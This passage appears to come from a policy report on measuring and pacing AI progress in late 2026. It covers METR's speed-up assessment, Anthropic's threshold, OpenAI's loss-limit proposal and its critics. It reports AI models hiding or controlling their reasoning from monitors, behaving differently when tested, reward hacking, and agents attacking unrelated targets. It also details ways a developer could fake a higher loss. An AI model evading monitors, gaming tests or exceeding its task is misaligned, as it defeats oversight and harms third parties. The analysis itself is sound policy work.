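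Even so, the result surprised some of METR's own staff and outside forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Outsiders had the public scores, Anthropic's surveys and its September figures, and most still underestimated the change. The assessment is therefore the clearest case so far of the public learning something new from a measurement, although this happened about a year after the acceleration began.

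### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A company can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI, such as more chips or one good idea, which would not start a feedback loop. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. Other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

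If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then without AI Anthropic would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR found that models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers told METR of "signs of life".

A twofold speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Cotra (2026) works this out in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She did not take part in METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence.

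A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the software uses that power. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in total. If the total doubles to four and computing power still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so it has to improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute two-thirds of the progress instead of half, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

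Better software takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour.

Lastly, researchers make the easiest improvements first, so they need more and more help just to keep up the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that after several months they would need ten times as much labour. She compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, because hiring ten times as many people would help much less. Anthropic's employees informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

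The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker evidence than it looks, because each of Cotra's steps rests on an assumption that could change the answer severalfold, as she acknowledges, and METR had already shown how unreliable self-reports of this kind are. The argument is still right about the direction, because if AI has doubled the overall pace, its effect on the people doing the research must be well above twofold.

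Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes AI's share of the acceleration. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computing power to test them. This research computing power is separate from the power used to train the final models, which METR had ruled out as the cause. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if only labour grows, but twice as much if research computing power also doubles. Tadepalli calculates that counting the growth in research computing power reduces AI's share to less than half.

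Tadepalli's argument depends on whether Anthropic did what it had an incentive to do. Also, if Anthropic bought more computers because AI had made experiments more worthwhile, AI still caused the change indirectly. For someone designing a limit, it matters more that inspectors can count chips more easily than they can count the ideas an AI system contributes. He concludes that his result favours rules that restrict computing power for research.

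The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread started in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which were not good enough at the time. So perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

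This explanation fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and public data alone can't rule it out. A late gain from reinforcement learning would give Anthropic one increase in speed and then a steady pace, as it did for OpenAI, whereas the pace should keep rising if AI is doing the research. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but the material Anthropic removed includes the evidence for that view. It may take another year of scores to tell which explanation is right, and if AI is doing the research, progress would accelerate during that year.

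*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that people drew from the assessment. Davidson, who wrote the early proposal for company speed limits, now strongly believes that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips. A twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the view that a shortage of computing power stops such gains almost at once, but a shortage could still appear later. If Tadepalli is right, even this is too optimistic, because Anthropic's labour and computing power grew together, so the shortage could not have appeared.

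### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. According to Cotra, the text also omits METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

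METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own conclusions depended on them. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing, but they still have to trust METR's judgement more than METR itself thought ideal.

Mowshowitz reads the published index as the part of the case METR was allowed to make, and thinks the full case is stronger. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers who saw the redacted evidence might still disagree about whether progress has more than doubled.

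METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. That gives an evaluator a reason to soften its criticism, though METR's public complaint suggests that it didn't do so here. A regulator with a legal right to the data would not have the same worry. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would give legislators the full version while keeping it from competitors.

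Anthropic described computing power in September as among the easiest inputs to verify. METR had planned to examine how the company divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the plan halfway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public still has only Anthropic's own account of this measure, which would be central to any agreement to slow down.

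### What the range means for a rule

METR's range is wide enough to support quite different decisions. The table shows what each figure would mean for a rule that applies once progress doubles in speed.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the old rate | Progress in one year, at the old rate | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's judgement, low end | 1.3 | 1.3 years | no |
| Index, all developers' models | 1.4 | 1.4 years | no |
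| Index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.9 years | just short |
| METR's judgement, centre | about 2 | about 2 years | borderline |
| METR's judgement, high end | 3 | 3 years | yes |

The time left for a response varies just as much. If a dangerous ability was 12 months away at the old pace, it is about nine months away at the low end of the range and four months away at the high end. A government that started at once and needed nine months to put a rule into force would barely be in time in the first case and would be five months late in the second.

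Whoever writes such a rule also has to decide how certain the evidence must be. The confidence interval for Anthropic's index runs from about a fifth below the central estimate to nearly half above it. If later intervals have the same proportions, a rule that applies only when the whole interval is above 2 would take effect at a central estimate of about 2.5, while one that applies as soon as the interval includes 2 would take effect at about 1.4. A company could follow either rule in good faith, but under the first it would reach a much higher speed before it had to act. More data would narrow the interval, but collecting it takes months, and the models keep improving during that time.

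### Anthropic's threshold, and how the company crossed it

Anthropic already had a rule of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary of the version that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation by AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

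AI does not have to cause the whole doubling for these conditions to be met. If overall progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, both conditions hold, even though AI alone accounts for a speed-up of only 1.8. The conditions can also be met before the doubling happens, because it is enough for the company to expect it. However, the comparison is with the *fastest* sustained rate of earlier years. If that rate was higher than the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which METR used, METR's "twice as fast" would fall short of the threshold.

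In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models as of July 15. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than twofold. METR also read a private version, which was less definite (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

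The public statement was technically accurate, since a factor of 1.97 is less than two. But METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more, and the difference mattered because the threshold is exactly two. Readers of the public version would have thought the company was safely below it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed this early-warning threshold.

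No outsider was in a position to correct the report when it came out. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of such reports but had not done so. He also objects to the month between the date the report covered and its publication, a delay that would have seemed short a year earlier. METR's review appeared in November, nearly four months after July 15. At twice the old speed, Anthropic had by then made more progress than it used to make in seven months.

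Anthropic's public position then changed within about a week. At the beginning of November, it told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's assessment followed on November 5. The next day, Cotra wrote that, based on the assessment and the policy's wording, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

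The distinction affects who can check the decision. Outside evaluators can compare an observed speed with benchmark scores, as METR did. An expectation rests on the company's internal forecasts, which were among the material Anthropic redacted. In this case, using expectations brought the declaration forward, as an early-warning threshold is meant to do. But a company that wanted to delay could just as easily report a slightly lower expectation, and few outsiders would be able to tell.

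The declaration did not trigger an automatic pause. In February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and in November the organisers of a Center for AI Safety statement held that decision against it. The company released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, in the same month it declared the threshold met. The immediate effect of the declaration was that investors, legislators and competitors knew more about Anthropic's speed. To change that speed, the company would have needed a further rule, such as a waiting period before each new model could help build the next.

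## OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold without having to slow down. Twelve days later, on November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that developers set a limit directly on pretraining loss, a model's prediction error before reinforcement learning. Companies had treated this figure as one of their most sensitive secrets, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures with the proposal because he thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed the benefit to competitors.

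### How loss and perplexity work

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols, and gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how researchers turn these probabilities into a score. They take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm, and average the results over a test text. The average is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity:

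*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and each *p* is the probability of one correct token. Perplexity is e^*L*, so it rises and falls with *L*.

Suppose a test text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69. The loss is their average, 0.92, and the perplexity is e^0.92, or about 2.5. This means the model's uncertainty is, on average, equivalent to a choice among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

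A model that predicts text better can also compress it into less space. An ideal code stores a token of probability *p* in −log₂ *p* bits, so the three tokens in the example take one, two and one bits, or four in total. A model that gave them higher probabilities could store them in fewer bits.

The test text must be new to the model, which could otherwise score well by memorising it. OpenAI tests its models on its own code, which it has never published. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes, quotes OpenAI staff who call this code their best test and joke that "a model is its monorepo loss". A monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code.

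### Pachocki's argument for a common limit

Pachocki published the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on one fixed sample of this code. He also described what models could do at different levels of loss. 杨 (2026) summarises these descriptions in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*. The table adds the perplexities.

| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|
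| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | effective step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | below 2.2 | major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 2.1 | solving hard open problems in mathematics one after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | further major abilities that nobody can yet name |

He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026) reports his account of researchers watching, on the company's chat system, as a model solved problems they had thought about for years. OpenAI had not trained the model for those problems. If he is right, a company can use a falling loss as a warning of abilities it has no test for, which it can't do with benchmarks.

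Earlier research by Du, Zeng and colleagues, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), supports part of this. They found that models with the same loss did about equally well on many tasks, even if they differed in size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain value. But these models shared the same kind of data, tokens and design, and the researchers found the values by looking at finished models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Loss can therefore be a sign that new abilities are coming, but it doesn't show which ones.

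Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes out while it works. After the first milestone, developers would agree on another limit.

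OpenAI found that as models' loss falls, they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes monitors that read this reasoning less useful. The proposal would therefore hold back progress in pretraining until something better can replace these monitors.

A limit on loss could also take effect earlier than a limit on what finished models can do. Researchers can predict a model's final loss before they train it, as the OpenAI staff in *GPT 4.5* point out, so a company could know before starting a large training run that the model would cross the limit. Researchers can test hacking ability only once they have a model that can attempt the hacking, as was the case with Claude Mythos Preview.

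Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be or who would enforce it. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, reports that three people at OpenAI quickly said they were not making a specific proposal. Sam Altman, the company's CEO, called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. 苏 describes critics who suspected OpenAI of using common limits to buy itself time. A limit that helps OpenAI could still be good for everyone, but the suspicion is a reason for someone outside the company to set it.

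### The difficulties Pachocki named

Pachocki acknowledged four difficulties with the proposal. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, lists and answers them. One is that companies cannot compare their losses directly, because they use different test data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the negative logarithms of the probabilities they assign to its tokens add up to 900 for each. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their models' losses are 0.90 and 0.60, because loss is averaged over tokens.

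According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this distortion. Larsen and colleagues think an outside organisation could fairly easily put together a test text for all companies.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model can do in practice. A regulator can't tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can write an exploit or help someone make a weapon, so it is hard to justify one limit over another. Pretraining loss leaves out progress made after pretraining, such as training a model to reason at length.

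The last difficulty is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Even a perfect reader couldn't predict some text, such as a name a programmer chose arbitrarily, so the loss on real text can't reach zero. As models approach this floor, a small further drop may bring a large gain in intelligence. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and a newer internal OpenAI model has 0.732, a drop of 0.029. The newer model would have removed 18% of the loss above the floor if the floor were 0.60, but 48% if it were 0.70.

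Larsen and colleagues are not very concerned about the floor or the weak link to practical tasks, because these problems make it hard to decide *when* to slow down, and they think developers should slow down now. This reasoning works for people who already agree with them. A government that wants evidence that it is time to slow down would still need other tests.

### METR's reading of the new data

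Two days after Pachocki's post, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham, writing for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop of 0.05 used to take more than two years and now takes about four months. They left OpenAI's internal model out of the calculation.

The ratio between these speeds is about seven, with METR giving a range of roughly four to ten, according to 机器之心. METR found no acceleration of that size in the capabilities index. A given drop in loss therefore does not always bring the same gain in ability, so nobody can convert a faster fall in loss directly into a faster gain in ability.

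The ratio is large partly because progress in the earlier period was slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through reinforcement learning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, so part of the acceleration may come from a return to pretraining work after some time in which it had produced little.

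The test itself might also explain some of the bend. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, was concerned that the bend could be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result. A company can also put more code into its training data, which would lower a model's loss on a code test more than on other text. OpenAI switched to a different set of tokens with GPT-4o in 2024, which may have distorted comparisons with older models but could not by itself have caused a bend in 2026.

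A faster fall in loss also does not show that AI is now improving itself. According to 苏, Pachocki attributed the speed-up mainly to long-running research and more computing power, and only a small part of it to AI automation. But he expected AI to help produce fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027. A limit on loss would apply whatever caused the speed-up, whereas a rule like Anthropic's threshold requires someone to decide how much AI contributed.

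The new trend leaves little time to agree on a limit, whatever its cause. OpenAI's internal model needs to improve by only 0.032 to reach 0.70, the start of the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities. This would take about a year and a half at the old speed, but only two and a half months from his post at the new one, until early February 2027. METR's range would put the date between mid-January and early April. These dates depend on the recent pace continuing, but even the latest is too soon for a government that needs nine months to put a rule into force.

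Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, offers a partial check. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that readers can compare the two curves' shapes but not their heights, because each company uses its own data and units. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.250, or about 0.020 a year. By November an internal model had reached 0.225, a fall of about 0.043 a year since April. Anthropic's pretraining also sped up, then, but by a factor of about two rather than seven. The strongest released model, Fable 5.2, has a loss of 0.237, so nearly half of the drop since April was in models that Anthropic had not released. A published loss curve can therefore mislead people if it leaves out unreleased models.

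### Why Anthropic objected

Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but thought companies could not rely on it alone as a limit. His clearest evidence comes from OpenAI's models. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports from his post, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
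| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

The long flat stretch in OpenAI's curve is even stronger evidence for this. Time horizons grew from minutes to hours between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a company could have made most of that progress, including developing reasoning models, without crossing a limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss.

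The limit might still have made further progress more expensive. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a model learns between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token, while in reinforcement learning it may work for a long time before getting a single score. But o3 shows that a little information of the right kind can greatly improve a model. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that further training could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could probably help build smarter ones despite the limit.

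Kaplan also thought a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. A company that could no longer improve its pretrained models might take a smaller, cheaper one and train it with much more reinforcement learning. The company might even move ordinary next-token training into the later stage, where it would not count toward the limit.

He fears this because reinforcement learning rewards whatever earns a high score, including behaviour the developer did not want. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, which are simulated tasks that score the model's behaviour. If the scoring in one is flawed, intensive training can teach the model to exploit the flaw and to pursue high scores in other settings too. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents.

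As further evidence, Kaplan compared four models that went through later training at the same time. An automated audit scored each for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. The smallest, Claude Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. Kaplan thinks smarter pretrained models generalise better from training that teaches them to behave well.

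He called this evidence preliminary, and it has two weaknesses. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may simply have behaved better during the audit. The comparison also leaves out the case he worries about, a small model that gets more reinforcement learning than a large one. A fair test would compare the behaviour of models of different sizes that had been brought to the same overall ability with different amounts of reinforcement learning.

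Some evidence also supports OpenAI's position. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, and Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier Claude models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Both changes make it harder for a monitor to detect a stronger model's plans. Kaplan replied that stronger pretraining also improves the models used as monitors. He may be right, but even a better monitor can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

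Larsen's team and Kaplan agree that a limit on loss would be incomplete but disagree about whether it would be better than no limit. Larsen and colleagues treat the freedom to continue reinforcement learning as a gap that developers can fill later. Kaplan thinks the gap itself would cause harm by redirecting money and computing power into riskier work. Some redirection seems likely, since a company that can't use its computers for better pretraining will look for the next best use. Whether the result would be more dangerous depends on how much reinforcement learning the companies would add, which neither side has estimated.

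Loss does have an advantage over training computation, the measure that current laws use, because a limit on loss would also account for better training methods. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less, including some that were the most capable available. Kaplan thinks training methods have improved so much that a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that amount in a single run.

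### How a company could fake a high loss

Under a limit on loss, a company would want to make its models look worse than they are. This is often easier than making them look better, which is what people usually worry about.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example that a company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss would also be infinite, and it would comply with any limit.

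Nobody would be fooled by that, but a milder version could work. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.68, and one token in 50 is a common symbol that it predicts well. The company trains the model to give this symbol a hundredth of its usual probability. Each time the symbol appears, the loss on that token rises by ln 100, or about 4.6. Averaged over all tokens, the loss rises by about 0.09, to 0.77. The model would then look weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, but a little more training could undo the change.

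Kaplan also describes less obvious ways that developers could raise a model's loss without making it worse after reinforcement learning. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, which lowers its loss, and they could change this schedule. They could add other training goals, or train the model to produce text in a different way from predicting one token after another. They could also let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by raising it.

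Some of these changes also have legitimate uses, which makes a rule against them hard to write. A company might train a model to predict several tokens at once because this works better, rather than to raise the loss. Larsen and colleagues admit that it may be quite unclear what counts as cheating here.

They conclude that the limit would have to depend either on the companies' good faith or on skilled auditors. The auditors would read the training programs and search the data for anything suspicious. They could also train the model a little further to see whether its loss dropped quickly, which would suggest that the company had hidden an ability. In the example above, an auditor would notice the odd symbol as soon as they looked at the loss for each kind of token. An unusual training goal would be harder to judge, because no quick test can show what the loss would have been with the usual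 one.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman called loss very easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim replied that most other measures are easier to manipulate, but agreed that a company could deliberately make its loss worse on a known dataset. Both can be right. Companies that want to look good would find it difficult to lower their loss on a large, secret test text without real progress, but a limit would give them a reason to raise their loss, which is easy.

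### The overhang

A limit on loss restricts the models a company trains, but its researchers can still look for better training methods and save them for when the limit ends. Researchers call such unused progress an overhang. Lorica notes that Anthropic also raised this concern about the proposal.

The size of the overhang depends on how well research continues without new frontier models. In the worst case, it continues at full speed. For example, a company has a model with a loss of 0.73, its methods improve by 0.156 a year, and a limit stops it from training anything better for six months. It then needs one month to train the next model.

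| Loss | Months to reach it without a limit | Months to reach it with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | about 2 | 7 |
| 0.65 | about 6 | 7 |

The limit delays a loss of 0.70 by about five months but a loss of 0.65 by only one. Without the limit, the company might train several models on the way to 0.65, and people could study each of them. With the limit, which people want in order to prevent sudden jumps, the company could jump from 0.73 to 0.65 in a single step, skipping the range in which Pachocki expects new abilities to appear.

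The real overhang would probably be smaller. During the limit, researchers couldn't do the large training runs needed to check that some methods work at full size, or use stronger models to help with their research. Reinforcement learning would also continue, so companies would release some of their progress along the way.

An overhang is also dangerous because someone could leak or steal the saved methods, and a thief would not have promised to respect the limit. Larsen and colleagues point out that a company that broke its promise could very quickly get back close to the old trend.

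They still favour the proposal. Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. If companies move computers from research to safety work, for example, they can later move them back. The months gained can still outweigh the harm from faster progress afterwards, especially if people use them to build better monitors. Developers could also lift the limit gradually, or keep it in force, to avoid releasing the overhang all at once.

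Larsen and colleagues expect that people would notice the worst cheating and improve the standard over time. The proposal would also create the first real standard for pacing, and companies could add further limits to it. This benefit most likely outweighs the risk that companies treat a limit on loss as sufficient. They support the proposal only if a reasonable outside organisation judges compliance, and would support it much more strongly if it also restricted research into pretraining methods. They think other ways of pacing AI would work even better.

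The case for the proposal is much weaker without an outside judge and some restraint on that research, because the companies could report whatever loss suited them and save their discoveries for later. If both were in place, the proposal could gain several months, which is more time than any measurement alone has gained.

### Why targets spoil measures

A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to change its value, and this can happen even when everyone is honest. Economists and AI researchers call this problem Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

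Suppose a model's ability is the sum of what it gains from pretraining and what it gains from reinforcement learning. As long as companies improve both, pretraining alone is a fairly good measure of ability. When a rule caps pretraining, companies put all their effort into reinforcement learning. Ability then rises while the gains from pretraining stay the same, so pretraining is no longer a good measure of ability, even though every company has obeyed the rule and reported its loss correctly.

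Selection has a similar effect. If a company has ten model designs that would all end up at the permitted loss, it will choose the one that is most capable after further training. Models at the limit will be more capable than past models with the same loss, so a limit based on past models will be too loose.

Kaplan responds by proposing several measures. Companies would still use pretraining loss as an early warning, but would also measure the general ability of finished models, for example with a capabilities index. They would also test how well models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that work still involves people. Embedded evaluators, whom both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit, would test the strongest internal models as well as the released ones.

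How a rule combines measures matters as much as which measures it uses. Suppose a rule stops any model with a loss below 0.89 or a capability score above 140 (both limits are invented). Of the OpenAI models in the table above, it would stop GPT-4.5 because of its loss, and o1 and o3 because of their scores. If a model had to cross both limits, the rule would stop none of them, so companies would have good reason to argue for that version.

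The first version produces more false alarms. If each of four measures gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will do so about 19% of the time. That may be acceptable if a false alarm leads to a few weeks of extra testing, but less so if it stops a company's development for a year.

Using several measures makes cheating harder if a company would have to cheat on each one differently. Kaplan is too optimistic in arguing that a company can lower its score on a capabilities index only by making its product worse or by lying, which auditors can more easily detect. A model's score also depends on its tools and how long it may work on a problem. Anthropic itself tested Claude models with their best internal setup and OpenAI's models with their public one. A company could get a lower score with a weaker setup and still sell the same product, so evaluators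 would need to choose the setup themselves.

The measures can also fail together. A model that recognises tests might deliberately do badly on those for ability and behave well on those for monitoring. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of both testing and training as their loss falls. If he is right, adding more tests of the same kind would be least helpful for the models that most need testing. Loss may be less exposed to this problem because researchers measure it before reinforcement learning, and this is one reason to keep it among the measures.

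Even an honest set of tests has gaps. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) compares general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has rooms of oddly chosen objects and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. The paper argues that any benchmark is specific and finite, so it can't represent general ability. OpenAI's loss has the same weakness despite its broad purpose, because it is measured on one company's code. Adding more measures would cover more abilities, but one that nobody thought to test could still appear.

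Adding more measures of ability also doesn't reduce the overhang, because companies can keep saving up discoveries as long as they train no model that crosses a limit. For this reason, Stein-Perlman wants to restrict AI research itself. He prefers a cap on computing power, followed by a delay between training a model and using it, which is similar to the waiting period that Anthropic's CEO has proposed. Neither the cap nor the delay requires companies to agree on how capable a model is before slowing down.

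## Anthropic's waiting period before new models help build the next

Anthropic adopted a delay of this kind on November 30, 2026, when its chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He also asked Congress to impose a longer wait on every frontier company. His proposed law would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so unlike Stein-Perlman's version, it requires people to agree on how capable a model is.

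Amodei moved from measuring AI to limiting it within about six months. In June, he said strong rules had been hard to get earlier because most policymakers saw AI as something like a new consumer app, and nobody knew what form its larger effects would take. By then he wanted mandatory tests and government power to block dangerous models. Anthropic also suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down.

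### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

On September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing how quickly companies make models more capable. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own next generation. METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up, made two months later, supports this for Anthropic. The second was that AI agents OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task.

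The damage was small, but he feared that an equally misaligned and more capable group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months. That would be between March and September 2027. If a government started work on a rule the day the essay was published and needed nine months to put it into force, the rule would take effect in June, in the middle of that period.

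People proposed pausing AI as early as 2023, but Amodei thought this made little sense at the time because it was unclear what anyone would do with the extra months. Models then could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception or hacking, so studying them would have revealed little about these risks. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thought an extra year or two of this work could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is convincing for alignment research but not for legislation. Lawmakers could have used more time in 2023, since California took nearly three years after ChatGPT's release to pass even a transparency law.

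The September plan had three steps, though Amodei did not insist on their order. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

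### Embedded evaluators and bank supervisors

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner with roughly the same access as an employee. Evaluators would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. By the end of November, Anthropic had let in METR, SecureBio and Accenture, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

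Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison with banks. Banks have supervisors only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, and he thinks this kind of monitoring does not work without such force. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them will eventually apply to join the company, while the money to match those salaries would probably come from Anthropic's investors. He instead compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron. He quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

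METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn supports much of this. Anthropic redacted key evidence and offered a job to a member of METR's team, but METR still told the public that the company had plausibly crossed its own threshold in July. An evaluator without legal powers can therefore embarrass a company, but cannot make it publish its data or stop a training run.

### The proposals for Congress

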